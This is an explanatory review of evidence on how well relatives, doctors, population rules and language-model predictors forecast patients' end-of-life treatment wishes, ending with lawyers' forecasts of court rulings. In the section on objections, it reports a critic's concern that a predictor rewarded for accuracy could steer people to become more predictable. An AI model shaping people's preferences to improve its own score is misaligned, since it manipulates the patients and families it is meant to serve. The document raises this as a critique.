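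None of the four combinations significantly improved surrogates' accuracy in any scenario or for any treatment. Surrogates who had read the patient's written wishes, and in some cases discussed them, did about as well as those who relied only on knowing the patient. Both groups were right about 70% of the time, close to the 68% average from the questionnaire studies.

The trial could have missed a small benefit. Each of its five groups had only about 80 pairs. In Zettel-Watson's study of couples, which Clayton and colleagues reviewed, individual accuracy had a standard deviation of 15 to 17 percentage points. If the spread was similar here, a comparison between two groups had a margin of error of about five points either way. The trial would almost certainly have detected a ten-point gain, but it could easily have missed a three-point gain.

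Angela Fagerlin, one of the researchers, told American Medical News that medicine involves too many contingencies to list in a living will, which leaves surrogates under pressure to interpret it correctly. She added that most people she had interviewed did not have strong beliefs about particular treatments. Someone without a firm view still has to come up with an answer for the form, and may give a slightly different one on the researchers' questionnaire.

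Among pairs in which the patient had never completed a directive, those who discussed one felt more comfortable afterward and believed the surrogate understood the patient better. The surrogates' predictions were no more accurate, so this is another case in which confidence grew but knowledge did not. That confidence may still help a widow who later has to live with the decision.

### Doctors who have never met the patient

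In a companion study, *Accuracy of primary care and hospital-based physicians' predictions of elderly outpatients' treatment preferences*, Coppola and colleagues (2001) tested whether directives help doctors predict what patients want. They used the same four treatments and nine scenarios with 82 elderly outpatients. Predictions came from 24 primary care doctors who treated these patients and 17 emergency and critical care doctors who had never met them. The doctors had no directive, a value-based one or a scenario-based one, and the researchers compared the doctors with family surrogates.

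Relatives were more accurate than doctors, and hospital doctors without a directive were the least accurate. Neither kind of directive helped the primary care doctors. The scenario-based directive made hospital doctors significantly more accurate, and more confident, in some scenarios.

A directive would seem to help strangers most, because a wife probably already knows that her husband dreads being kept alive in a coma, while an emergency doctor does not. This does not explain why primary care doctors failed to improve, since they were less accurate than relatives and had room to improve. They may have relied on their existing impression of the patient and given the document too little weight. The hospital doctors' gain may also have been partly luck, since it came from 17 doctors and appeared in only some of the nine scenarios. The two studies fit the idea that a directive substitutes for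 knowing the patient, but they support it only weakly.

Even a modest benefit to doctors who do not know the patient could matter in practice. Coppola and colleagues point out that primary care doctors were withdrawing from hospital work, and that emergency and critical care specialists are most often involved in deciding whether to start life support. When no relative can be reached, the useful comparison is between how well these doctors judge with a directive and without one.

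### Whether talking helps

An earlier study suggests that conversation helps a lot. In *The Accuracy of Substituted Judgments in Patients With Terminal Diagnoses*, Sulmasy and colleagues (1998) looked for factors associated with surrogates' accuracy. According to Clayton and colleagues, surrogates whose patients had spoken to them in detail about end-of-life care had 1.89 times the odds of a correct prediction (95% confidence interval 1.56 to 2.28). If surrogates who had not had such a talk were right 60% of the time, those who had would be right about 74% of the time.

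However, Sulmasy and colleagues did not decide which families talked. Families who discuss death in detail may be closer, or the patient may have unusually clear views, and either would make the patient's wishes easier to predict even without a conversation. Accuracy in the same study was also higher when the patient had a high school diploma (odds ratio 1.73) or private insurance (1.35). Researchers can adjust for education and insurance much more easily than for how well two people get on.

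Other observational studies are less encouraging. In Moorman's 2008 study of 2,750 couples, patients' discussions were associated with less uncertainty among their surrogates, but no kind or amount of planning was associated with fewer errors. According to *Can surrogates really know patients' wishes?*, David Wendler, who worked on the 2006 review of surrogate accuracy, reported that surrogates did even worse after discussing preferences. Patients and surrogates may not even agree on whether they have had such a discussion. In Fried's 2017 study of 350 pairs, their accounts of whether they had taken part in various planning activities matched only about 75% of the time.

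Random assignment removes most of these problems, so the trial by Ditto and colleagues is better evidence of a discussion's effects. But it tested one discussion of a form, among outpatients who mostly had to imagine being gravely ill. Sulmasy's patients had terminal diagnoses, and some had presumably talked with their families many times. Both results could be correct if relatives learn something from years of talking that they don't learn from one session.

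Later trials with sicker patients found somewhat more benefit. In *Effectiveness of an Advance Care Planning Intervention in Adults Receiving Dialysis*, Song, Manatunga and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned US dialysis clinics to usual care or a structured conversation, and enrolled 426 pairs of patients and surrogates. In the structured conversation, a trained nurse or social worker spent about an hour with each pair, asking how they understood the illness, filling gaps in their knowledge and helping them settle on goals. Two weeks later, patient and surrogate separately chose between prolonging life, comfort and "I am not sure" for two scenarios, a severe complication and advanced dementia. A pair counted as agreeing only if their answers matched in both scenarios.

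In the conversation group, 61.0% of pairs agreed, compared with 50.3% under usual care. The gain is real, but it does not necessarily mean that surrogates knew patients better. The researchers counted a pair as disagreeing if both people answered "not sure", so a conversation that only helped the patient make up her mind could raise the score. Agreement under usual care also rose by 11 points from the start of the study, perhaps because answering the questionnaire prompted people to talk at home.

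Uneven dropout is another concern. By the two-week interview, the conversation group had lost 49 of its 231 pairs and the usual-care group 8 of its 195. If the missing pairs had kept agreeing at their group's original rate, agreement would have been about 57% in the conversation group and 50% in the usual-care group.

Martins, Sousa and colleagues (2022) ran a smaller trial in a Portuguese palliative care service, reported in *Do surrogates predict patient preferences more accurately after a physician-led discussion*. A doctor spent 40 to 50 minutes with each of 29 pairs of patients and surrogates, going over the directive the patient had just completed. Another 29 pairs had a meeting of the same length about symptoms. A month later, the surrogates filled in the form again on the patients' behalf.

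Agreement about resuscitation rose from 72% to 83% in the discussion group and fell from 66% to 62% in the group without discussion. Across all 12 questions on the form, agreement rose by an average of about seven points with discussion and fell by about three without. None of the changes was statistically significant. This is unsurprising with 29 pairs per group, since a single pair changes the agreement rate on a question by more than three points.

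The trials suggest that a long, guided conversation about an illness the patient already has may slightly increase the pair's agreement, at least for a few weeks. They do not support a gain anywhere near the 14 points in the example based on Sulmasy's odds ratio. Ordinary medical practice probably achieves less than the trials did. Relias Media's *How Do Physicians Communicate About Advance Directives?* describes a study by Tulsky and others, who taped 56 primary care providers discussing directives with their patients. The conversations lasted about five minutes, the doctor did two-thirds of the talking, and the patient's values rarely came up.

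### Fourteen pairs and a video

The most dramatic result in this literature comes from Volandes's small dementia trial, where surrogates were right eight out of eight times with a video and two out of six without it. Chance alone would produce a split that lopsided less than 2% of the time. But the size of the effect is almost unknown, because eight out of eight is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 63%, and two out of six with one as high as 78%.

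The patients watched the video too, and all eight then chose comfort care, so guessing "comfort care" every time would also have scored 100%. In the group without the video, three patients chose comfort care, two chose life-prolonging care and one chose something in between, so their choices were harder for surrogates to predict.

A larger trial shows that the video changes what patients want. NEJM Clinician reports that 200 older people heard a description of advanced dementia, and 94 of them also watched a two-minute video of an 80-year-old woman who could no longer speak, walk or feed herself. Of those who only heard the description, 64% chose comfort care, compared with 86% of those who also saw the video. Someone who predicted "comfort care" for everybody would therefore be right 22 percentage points more often in the video group, without learning anything about any individual.

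The video may still be useful. People who have seen advanced dementia may make better-informed choices, and a surrogate who has seen the same video at least imagines the same illness. But a video can also push viewers towards one answer, for example by showing a patient at her worst. The gain in agreement can't show whether the video informed people or persuaded them.

### Vague words and unforeseen cases

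Directives must be clear to readers who cannot ask what the author meant, but many are badly worded. *Hope for the Future* gives "Do not keep me alive with machines" as a typical example. A dialysis patient who signs that sentence is already being kept alive by a machine and may not mean to refuse dialysis. Another patient might mean to refuse years on a ventilator but not a week on one while antibiotics clear his pneumonia. Phrases such as "no chance of survival" are also hard to apply, because doctors can seldom say that the chance is zero.

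A more precise instruction, such as "No ventilator for more than ten days", is easy to apply, but the patient would probably regret it if doctors expected him to recover on day twelve. This is Kaplow's trade-off between rules and standards, applied to one person. Statutes also have gaps, but courts can fill them over many cases, whereas a directive may get only one serious use.

Shalowitz and colleagues argue that no directive, however detailed, can give clear instructions for every clinical situation. According to figures collected by American Medical News, 64% of dying patients' living wills did not cover the patients' actual medical situation. Longer forms do not necessarily help. The Portuguese form lets people choose different treatments for three conditions, but every participant gave the same answers for all three. *Nurse-led advance care planning with older people who have end-stage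 kidney disease* reports a small trial in which patients could describe their wishes in broad terms, but many could not say what they would want in specific hypothetical circumstances.

Many directives also contain few instructions. *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients* (Khaleghparast, Mazloomzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2012 US study in which about 90% of heart failure patients' directives named a surrogate, but fewer than half gave specific instructions on treatments such as resuscitation or ventilation. Directives also can't guide doctors who don't have them, and American Medical News reported in 2009 that 62% of patients with living wills had not given them to their doctors.

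### Preferences that change

Even a clear directive that covers the right situation records only what someone wanted on the day he signed it. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) reviewed the studies that had asked people about their wishes more than once. In 17 of the 24 studies with usable figures, more than 70% of preferences stayed the same. A newer review by Murali and colleagues is less reassuring, since at least half the patients changed something in 10 of 25 studies.

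The two reviews conflict less than they seem to, because they count different things. Suppose a patient answers seven questions and has a 90% chance of repeating each answer a year later. About 90% of preferences will then be stable, but 52% of patients will have changed at least one. Murali and colleagues reported the second kind of figure, and among the better studies it rose by about seven percentage points with each extra interview. Murali and colleagues also argue that earlier reviews relied on studies with only two interviews a short time apart, which would miss later changes and any that patients had reversed by the second interview.

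Auriemma and colleagues found that refusals of treatment were generally more stable than requests for it, and that the preferences of hospital patients and seriously ill outpatients were more stable than those of older people without a serious illness. Preferences were also more stable among patients who had already done some planning, though they may have planned because their views were firm. A seriously ill person's refusal of treatment is therefore a better basis for a written rule than a healthy person's request for it.

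The most stable wishes can also be the least informative. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks. At the outset, 89% said it was important to be comfortable, and 86% gave a stable rating throughout. Only 43% said it was important to extend life, and 61% gave a stable rating on that. A doctor can assume that a patient wants to be comfortable without reading a directive. Patients differ more on whether they want to live longer, but they also change their minds about it more often.

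Patients may change their minds for reasons that make the earlier document a poor guide. In several of the studies that Murali and colleagues reviewed, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to change their preferences. Murali and colleagues also cite research in which terminally ill patients rated their will to live every 12 hours, and the ratings changed with their health and mood. *Elderly people's decisions about end-of-life medical treatment may change over time* describes work by Lockhart, Ditto and others in which people rated various states of health as better or worse than death. For four of the five most severe states, including coma and the loss of reason or memory, between a quarter and a third of those who first answered "worse than death" later switched to "better".

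Those people were imagining a coma on both occasions, so their change of mind does not show that patients come to accept such a life once they are living it. It does show that directives signed after the first interview would have misrepresented many of the people who signed them by the second. A surrogate can notice a change of mind if the patient still talks about it, but a directive stays the same until somebody revisits it, and *Hope for the Future* says this rarely happens as a person's health declines.

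### The case for directives

Accuracy on a questionnaire is a narrow test of a legal document. All these trials compare one surrogate with one patient, so they don't cover disagreements between relatives. The husband and parents of Terri Schiavo, an incapacitated Florida woman, fought in court over her care, and the publicity prompted many Americans to sign living wills. A written refusal would have given the court her own words instead of two conflicting accounts of her, though it might not have improved anyone's score on 36 hypothetical questions.

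Directives may also make decisions easier to bear. The physician and bioethicist John Lantos thinks substituted judgment is partly a fiction, but he told American Medical News that families find it easier to live with. He imagined a relative saying: "I'm not letting mom die. I'm simply carrying out her wishes." In the dialysis trial, surrogates who took part in the conversation were less anxious three months after the patient's death than those in the usual-care group, although depression and post-traumatic distress were similar. Because the trial tested a conversation and not a form, it is stronger evidence for planning than for written directives.

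*Advance care planning for the severely ill in the hospital* reports a Swiss trial of 115 patients in which trained facilitators helped one group work out their wishes. Six months later, hospital records contained resuscitation wishes for 89% of that group and 64% of the control group. Surrogates, doctors or both knew the patient's wishes in 62% of cases in the first group, compared with 30% in the control group. But the first group's wishes were no more likely to be fulfilled, except those about where they would last be cared for.

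Lantos recommends that everybody name a surrogate and that only patients with strong views about particular treatments write living wills. This advice fits the evidence well. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood has a firm, lasting wish about one particular treatment and can write it in a sentence that a stranger will understand. Somebody with vaguer feelings about "machines" benefits more from naming a surrogate.

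### Freedom to depart from the document

Many patients seem to want the person they choose to outrank their own instructions. *Patients who want their family and physician to make resuscitation decisions for them* (2000) used interviews with patients in five US teaching hospitals. The patients had already said whether they wanted resuscitation, and were then asked what should happen if they could no longer decide. Of the 513 older patients, 70.8% wanted their family and doctor to decide rather than follow the preference they had just stated, as did 78.0% of the 646 seriously ill patients.

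That question offered only two options. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2013) offered three in *How Important Is 'Accuracy' of Surrogate Decision-Making for Research Participation?* They asked 503 Michigan residents aged 50 or over whether they would join four kinds of medical research if they developed dementia, and whether they would give a relative no, some or complete leeway to go against that answer. Depending on the study described, 57% to 71% granted at least some leeway, but only 9% to 16% granted complete leeway. After a day of expert talks and group discussion, people were at least as willing to grant leeway as before, which suggests that their first answers were sincere.

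People unwilling to join the research were less likely than willing people to let a relative overrule them. Of those willing to join, 74% to 81% would let a relative keep them out, while 36% to 43% of the unwilling would let a relative enrol them. The pattern was close to the reverse in the hospital interviews, where patients who did not want resuscitation were more likely to leave the decision to others. However, joining an experiment is for other people's benefit, while being resuscitated is mainly for one's own, so there is no strong reason to expect the two patterns to match.

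In the newest pooled analysis, Khaleghparast and colleagues combined four studies of heart failure patients and estimated that 53.66% preferred a surrogate to make their decisions. The 95% confidence interval, from 16.9% to 90.43%, is too wide to settle how common this preference is. One study reported 2%, and the other three reported more than 57%. Without the 2% study, the estimate rises to 71%, but the interval is still wide, from about 52% to 91%.

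The figure also doesn't measure leeway, since a patient can want her daughter to decide and still expect her to follow the document exactly. In one place in their methods, the reviewers describe the same variable as the share of patients who had designated a surrogate. Completing that paperwork indicates even less about how much freedom the surrogate should have.

Kim and colleagues recommend that anyone asking people about their preferences for future research also ask how much leeway they want to give their surrogates. A treatment form could easily include the same question. A patient could write that her daughter may overrule her request for resuscitation but not her refusal of a feeding tube. Most of the trials scored surrogates as wrong whenever their answers differed from the patient's, even when the patient would have been content to let the surrogate choose differently.

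## Statistical and AI predictions of one person's choices

A surrogate who correctly predicts a patient's answer may be relying on years of knowing the patient, or only on a sense of what most people want. Researchers can test this by comparing relatives with a predictor that has no information about the patient as a person. If the predictor is as accurate as the relatives, knowing the patient has added little to their accuracy.

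### A rule that ignores the patient

Shalowitz and colleagues made this comparison in their 2007 paper. They built a simple rule from surveys of what Americans want, including one in which 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. The rule predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance that he will end up able to reason, remember and communicate, and that he will refuse it otherwise. It doesn't use his age, his religion or anything he has ever said.

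On scenarios taken from the surrogate studies, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%.

Since the rule gives every patient in a scenario the same answer, its accuracy is the share of patients who gave that answer. A base-rate predictor, which always picks the more common answer, would have done at least as well. The surrogates' skill score on these scenarios is therefore zero at best.

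But the scenarios were not a fair sample. The researchers needed to know how many patients wanted the treatment, and they left out scenarios that were not about saving life, were too vague about the treatment or its outcome, or involved a state of health that the surveys of public opinion did not cover. The remaining scenarios were probably easier for both the rule and the surrogates, who did ten points better on them than their overall average of 68%. Patients tended to agree about these scenarios, which raised the rule's score directly and also helped any surrogate who knew only what people generally want. The tie therefore comes mostly from questions on which personal knowledge was least useful.

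The rule that the researchers tested was also looser than "1%" suggests. Many scenarios gave no numbers and said only that recovery was "unlikely". Shalowitz and colleagues had the rule predict refusal whenever a scenario described the outlook in negative terms, but "unlikely" could easily mean a 5% chance, and at 5% the 1% rule would predict that the patient wants treatment. They made this decision after the studies' results were published, so hindsight may have made the rule look slightly more accurate than it was.

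Relatives may know something about the individual even when average accuracy is equal. Like the hypothetical surrogates in the resuscitation example, they could correctly identify some patients who disagree with the majority but make as many errors by wrongly assuming that others disagree.

### Predicting from the majority

Smucker, Houts and colleagues (2000), in *Modal Preferences Predict Elderly Patients' Life-sustaining Treatment Choices*, had already found much the same thing in a single group of patients. Predicting that each patient would want what the majority wanted worked as well as asking the surrogate. The patients, surrogates and illness scenarios were apparently the same as in Ditto's trial of advance directives.

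When the researchers went back to the patients two years later, the majority's answer had changed for a few combinations of illness and treatment, always towards refusal. Predictions from the majority were still more accurate than the surrogates', and adding details such as age and gender did not change that advantage. This counts somewhat against the view of Shalowitz and colleagues, who expected such details to make a predictor more accurate. They imagined a doctor entering the details of a patient with Alzheimer's disease and pneumonia, a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD, and getting back the share of similar men who would refuse antibiotics.

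*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used a survey of 1,811 Swiss people to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used information that a hospital would probably have on file, and a third added richer information about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners. The highest average accuracy was 70.6%, which is hard to judge without the base rate. If 65% of participants had given the same answer, for example, information about the individual would have made the best model less than six points more accurate than always predicting that answer.

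Relatives seem open to the use of such a predictor. Howard, Rivlin and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, interviewed 26 people who had recently made medical decisions for someone else, 14 of whom had known the patient for more than 40 years. Twenty-one said they would support using a predictor if it made surrogates more accurate. The other five said they had decided based on the patient's best interests, so a forecast of the patient's preferences was of no use to them. Many thought the surrogate should decide whether and how to use the predictor, whatever the patient would have preferred. Some also worried that hospitals would use it to deny expensive care, or that it would be biased against minority groups.

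### A language model of one patient

Some philosophers object to these predictors even if they are accurate. Sharadin compares using them to sentencing an offender partly on the reoffending rate of his race. On this view, a prediction about a patient should rest on whatever leads that patient to want or refuse treatment, and correlations among similar people are the wrong sort of evidence.

In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed a system that would meet this objection. They describe S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state who left no advance directive. Her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. Most women like her might refuse it, but her own emails and past decisions might suggest that she would accept it.

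The system would be a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, that developers adapt to one person by fine-tuning. This means giving an already trained model further training on a smaller collection of text, here text by or about the patient. Earp and colleagues suggest several sources:

- her emails, blog posts and medical records
- her answers to questions about treatment, given while she was well
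- her choices in games that force trade-offs between, say, living longer and staying independent
- what her relatives say she would want

Developers would train the model for longer on the medically relevant material. They could also start from a model trained on population surveys, which would combine the two approaches. The system would predict the patient's choice of treatment and estimate how certain she was about it and how much say she would want her family to have.

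A personalized predictor has to be more accurate than the majority's answer before anyone can credit its success to the personal data. Without any of the patient's emails, the 1% rule was right 78.5% of the time on its scenarios, whereas a coin toss is right half the time. Earp and colleagues therefore set too low a standard when they thought that such a system would only need to be somewhat more accurate than relatives, whose accuracy "seems to hover around chance".

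### The objections and the replies

In *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, Sharadin doubts that language models are suited to predicting patients' medical preferences. Earp and colleagues had argued that because language models are built to predict, they should be able to predict these preferences if given good enough data. Sharadin points out that climate models are also built to predict, yet nobody would use one to predict whether a patient wants dialysis. Developers train language models to predict the next piece of text, and it is not obvious why this should make them good at predicting a choice about life support.

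He also points out that small changes in wording, even ones irrelevant to the question, can substantially change a language model's output. Doctors would therefore need tested wording for each type of medical case. Different models respond best to different wordings, and fine-tuning can change which wordings work, so developers might have to repeat the tests for each patient's model.

In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues answer their critics. They accept that the wording problem is real, but think that developers can reduce it by testing prompts in advance and combining the results of several. They also note that people's answers depend on how a question is framed. They would validate a predictor with hypothetical questions, as in the surrogate studies, and, where possible, by studying people shortly before they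 lost capacity and again if they recovered. They say that only experiments can show how well such a system would work.

This is a fair reply to the technical objections, though it includes an admission that there was little direct evidence for the proposal. Early demonstrations of personalized models mostly showed that a model could imitate somebody's writing. A model fine-tuned on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's work produced answers much like his, but imitating his writing is a different skill from predicting whether he would want a ventilator.

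Sharadin objects on moral grounds that a system rewarded only for accurate predictions can earn more reward by making people easier to predict, as a video platform might do by steering viewers towards a narrower range of tastes. This seems less of a danger for an unconscious patient, whose preferences nobody can influence any more. But Earp and colleagues welcome a suggestion that the predictor could draft an advance directive for a healthy person to approve or edit. Somebody who has never thought about feeding tubes might well sign whatever the draft contains, which would make the prediction self-fulfilling.

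There is also disagreement about what the system should predict. Earp and colleagues say it should predict the treatment most consistent with the patient's deeper values, even if he would have chosen something else. A man with a morbid fear of needles might have refused an intravenous drug while he was well, but they don't think doctors should withhold it now for that reason. This is a sensible moral position, but it makes the system harder to test. If a prediction differs from the patient's questionnaire answer, the system's developers could call the difference either a mistake or an insight into his real values.

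Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that a personalized predictor, which its proponents call a P4, fails whether or not the patient's records contain the answer. If the records show what he thought about life support, the doctor and family would do better to read them directly, because fine-tuning loses the date of a remark, whom he was talking to and whether he was joking. If the records show nothing relevant, the model will still produce an answer, drawn from patterns in its general training data. For example, if people who order Chinese food and watch horror films tend to refuse life support, the model might predict from his takeaways and films that this patient would refuse. Personalization was meant to avoid relying on this sort of group statistic. The family could not easily tell that this had happened, especially if the answer were written in his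 style.

She would instead have an AI system search the patient's records for relevant statements and quote them with their dates and sources, leaving relatives and doctors to interpret them.

Marchegiani's argument works well when the evidence is either very clear or irrelevant. A clear email about life support needs no model to interpret it, and a history of takeaway orders is worthless. But many patients presumably leave something in between, such as thirty scattered remarks about hospitals, independence and a brother's last illness, none of which settles the matter. Marchegiani would have relatives combine these remarks into a prediction, but relatives in Ditto's trial were no more accurate after reading the patient's own directive. Her argument alone doesn't establish whether a model would do better.

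The two proposals may also be more similar than they seem. Earp and colleagues suggest that a model's predictions could come with reasons. In their example, the model cites an email from 1990 in which a man said he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate. If the family then checks the email, they are using the model in much the same way as they would use Marchegiani's search tool.

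### What the 85% figure means

Both sides discuss an experiment in which Park and others interviewed about 1,000 people for two hours each, then gave the transcripts to a language model and had it answer survey questions as each person would. Earp and colleagues write that "something like 85% accuracy" in medicine would be much better than most human surrogates achieve. Marchegiani, who gives the experiment's figure as 84%, doubts that a fine-tuned model would match it, because Park's model had the whole transcript as input when it answered.

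However, the 85% is the model's accuracy divided by the participants' own accuracy when they retook the survey two weeks later, not the share of answers the model got right. For example, if people repeated 80% of their answers, a score of 85% would mean that the model matched 68% of their answers, the same as the average for surrogates in the 2006 review.

Dividing by people's own consistency reasonably allows for the retest ceiling. To show whether the model learned anything from the interviews, the researchers would also need to compare it with a predictor that gives everyone the same answer.

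### The average answer and the person

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) made that comparison for language models on four public datasets. In each, researchers had given a model a description of a real person, called a persona, and asked it to predict that person's answers to survey questions.

They first split each answer into the average answer to the question and the person's deviation from it. Suppose a survey asks people how willing they would be to accept a feeding tube, from 0 to 100, and the average is 30. A woman answers 55, so her deviation is 25. If her settled view is 50, then 20 points of the deviation are stable and 5 are noise that would disappear if she answered again next month. Of the 20 stable points, 5 may come from a tendency to agree with whatever she is asked, which puts her answers 5 points above average on most questions. The other 15 are her particular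 attitude to feeding tubes, which is what a doctor would want to know.

A predictor that predicts 30 for everybody would miss this woman's answer by 25 points. On the usual scale, which subtracts the error from 100, that counts as 75% accuracy. So a predictor can score fairly well without using any information about her, as long as most people's answers are not very far from the average.

The models in all four datasets scored lower than this kind of predictor, which used the average of other people's answers:

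| Dataset | Model | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of the average answer | Variation in deviations explained by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy (a set of survey experiments) | GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 (a long survey in four waves) | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| ANES (a 2016 US election survey) | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210 (210 social science experiments) | Socrates, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

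The last column is the squared correlation between the predicted and actual deviations. The models did capture some differences between individuals. When Ahn and colleagues matched each Megastudy participant with a prediction meant for somebody else, the 4.4% fell almost to zero. But the models captured very little, and their errors about the average answers were enough to cancel the benefit.

Participants in Twin-2K-500 answered 49 of the questions twice, about four weeks apart, and Ahn and colleagues found that 61.2% of the variation in their deviations was stable. A low figure in that column therefore doesn't mean that people's deviations are mostly noise. The stable share is the most any predictor could explain by this retest measure, and the model explained 5.28%, or about a twelfth of it. Nearly all of the stable part (54.8 of the 61.2 points) was specific to particular questions, like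 the woman's attitude to feeding tubes. The model recovered about a tenth of that question-specific part, while the person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%.

The same arithmetic explains why two groups of researchers reached opposite conclusions about the same simulated people. Toubia and others compared the models' accuracy with how consistently people repeated their own answers, and the models scored well. In Ahn and colleagues' reconstruction, the model reached 89.0% of the human retest score, but predicting the average answer for everyone reached 92.6%. Peng and others instead checked, for each question, whether the model predicted higher answers for the people who gave higher answers. The average correlation was only about 0.2, because knowing the average answer does not help on that test.

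Relatives may be in a similar position. When couples predicted each other's ratings of food, films and kitchens, the younger couples were less than two points more accurate than a guess of the most common rating, and the older couples were less accurate than that guess. But the couples and the language models faced different questions. Twin-2K-500 covers subjects such as personality, economic preferences and views on policy, so its 61.2% may not hold for decisions about life support. Twin-2K-500 also measures stability over a month, while a surrogate may need to predict from what a patient thought years ago.

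### Richer personas, other models and fine-tuning

More detailed personas helped a little, as they should if the problem were a lack of information. In the Megastudy, GPT-4.1 explained 0.1% of the variation in deviations with an empty persona, 2.2% with demographic details and 4.4% with the person's full record from earlier surveys, including personality and economic measures.

Details about a person seem to help mainly when they bear on the question. On ten Twin-2K-500 questions about government policies, the model captured people's particular attitudes well enough to account for 13.4% of the variation. On 29 questions about other matters, the figure was 0.4%, though people's attitudes to those were nearly as stable. This fits Marchegiani's suspicion that a model helps little when the record contains nothing relevant. But Ahn and colleagues could not tell whether the records lacked the information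 or the model failed to use it.

The language model seems to have missed some of the useful information in the records behind the personas. In Twin-2K-500, ridge regression, a standard statistical method, used those records to explain 15.4% of the variation, almost three times as much as the language model did. Ridge regression had an important advantage because it also learned from other participants' answers to the question being predicted, but it still captured only a quarter of the stable variation.

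In the Megastudy, GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro each explained between 2.2% and 3.4%, less than GPT-4.1 did. None of these is among the strongest models now available. Ahn and colleagues had access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but used them to help with the writing and code. A current model might predict better, though newer models showed no sign of improvement in these tests.

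Fine-tuning made predictions about individuals worse. Before Peng and others fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers, its predictions were too alike. Afterward, they varied almost as much from person to person as real answers did, but the model predicted unusual answers for the wrong people. It accounted for only 1.7% of the variation in people's particular attitudes, down from 4.3%, and its estimates of the average answers also became less accurate. In Twin-2K-500, fine-tuning GPT-4.1-mini reduced the same figure from 5.7% to 0.5%. The SocSci210 models did well on experiments in their training data, but little or no better than an ordinary model on new ones.

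This casts doubt on the personalized patient predictor, which depends on fine-tuning, but doesn't test it directly. Those researchers trained one model on many people's survey answers, whereas Earp and colleagues propose a separate model for each patient, trained on the patient's own words.

### Learning from a person's own choices

A predictor might do better with examples of the person making similar choices. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng reports that GPT-4 predicted about 70% of choices between treatments. In one experiment, its accuracy rose from 53% with five sample questions to 64% with ten, then levelled off. This improvement may not reflect learning about a particular patient. In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues describe the 70% as accuracy at predicting average choices, from data in which patients' preferences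 were much alike, and say it is unclear whether models can predict how individuals differ.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested how well models predict one person's choices in moral dilemmas. Giving language models 20 of a respondent's decisions did little or nothing to help them predict that person's other decisions. A small neural network trained on the same 20 decisions was right 82% of the time, or 76% when the task allowed for indecision, so the examples contained usable information that the language models failed to use. Some of the network's accuracy could still come from views that most respondents share, since one person's 20 decisions also reveal a good deal about what people in general think.

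The highest score in a medical setting comes from a very small study. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026), 15 people aged 40 or over trained an agent based on GPT-4o to make resuscitation decisions for them. In each round, participants stated their preferences and then considered a scenario. They agreed with the agent 86.7% of the time, but it had the great advantage of receiving their preferences just beforehand. The scenarios also ranged from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness, so giving the majority's answer to each one might have scored well too.

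This evidence suggests asking people about the choice itself, or a very similar one, while they can still answer. A patient willing to answer 20 questions about ventilators and feeding tubes could instead write an advance directive, which his family could use without a predictor. A predictor would be worth the extra trouble if it could extend his answers to an illness he had not considered, where directives often fail. The SocSci210 models did well on familiar experiments but poorly on new ones, which suggests that extending answers in this way will be the hard part.

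## Forecasts of court decisions by lawyers, crowds and markets

Researchers can score legal forecasts against real rulings instead of answers to a questionnaire. Most of the evidence comes from the US Supreme Court, which decides fewer than a hundred argued cases a term and usually either affirms or reverses a lower court's ruling. (A term takes its name from the year in which it starts, so the 2024 term ran from October 2024 to the summer of 2025.)

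### Lawyers on their own cases

Most people who want a legal forecast ask their own lawyer. Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, tested such forecasts with 481 attorneys in 44 US states. Each attorney picked a case due to go to trial within 6 to 12 months, named the minimum result that would count as a win, and gave the probability of doing at least that well. The researchers phoned again after the case ended.

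On average, the lawyers gave themselves a 64% chance of meeting their goal, and 57% of them met it. The gap is only seven points because larger errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. The 65 lawyers who put their chances at 45% or less gave an average estimate of 27%, and 48% of them succeeded. Civil lawyers who put their chances above 75% gave an average estimate of 81%, and 63% of them succeeded. The second group's average estimate was 54 points higher than the first's, but its success rate was only 15 points higher. A client whose lawyer estimates an 80% chance of success probably has a chance closer to 60%.

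| Lawyer for | Cases | Average confidence | Met the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil plaintiff | 182 | 65.1% | 51.6% |
| Civil defendant | 155 | 65.1% | 62.6% |
| Prosecution | 79 | 72.8% | 67.1% |
| Criminal defendant | 65 | 50.1% | 43.7% |

Plaintiffs' lawyers overestimated their chances the most. Lawyers on both sides of civil cases put their chances of success at 65% on average. Both sides can be likely to succeed because each lawyer set her own goal, and a settlement can meet both goals. For example, if a plaintiff wants at least $50,000 and the defendant wants to pay no more than $80,000, a $60,000 settlement counts as a success for both lawyers.

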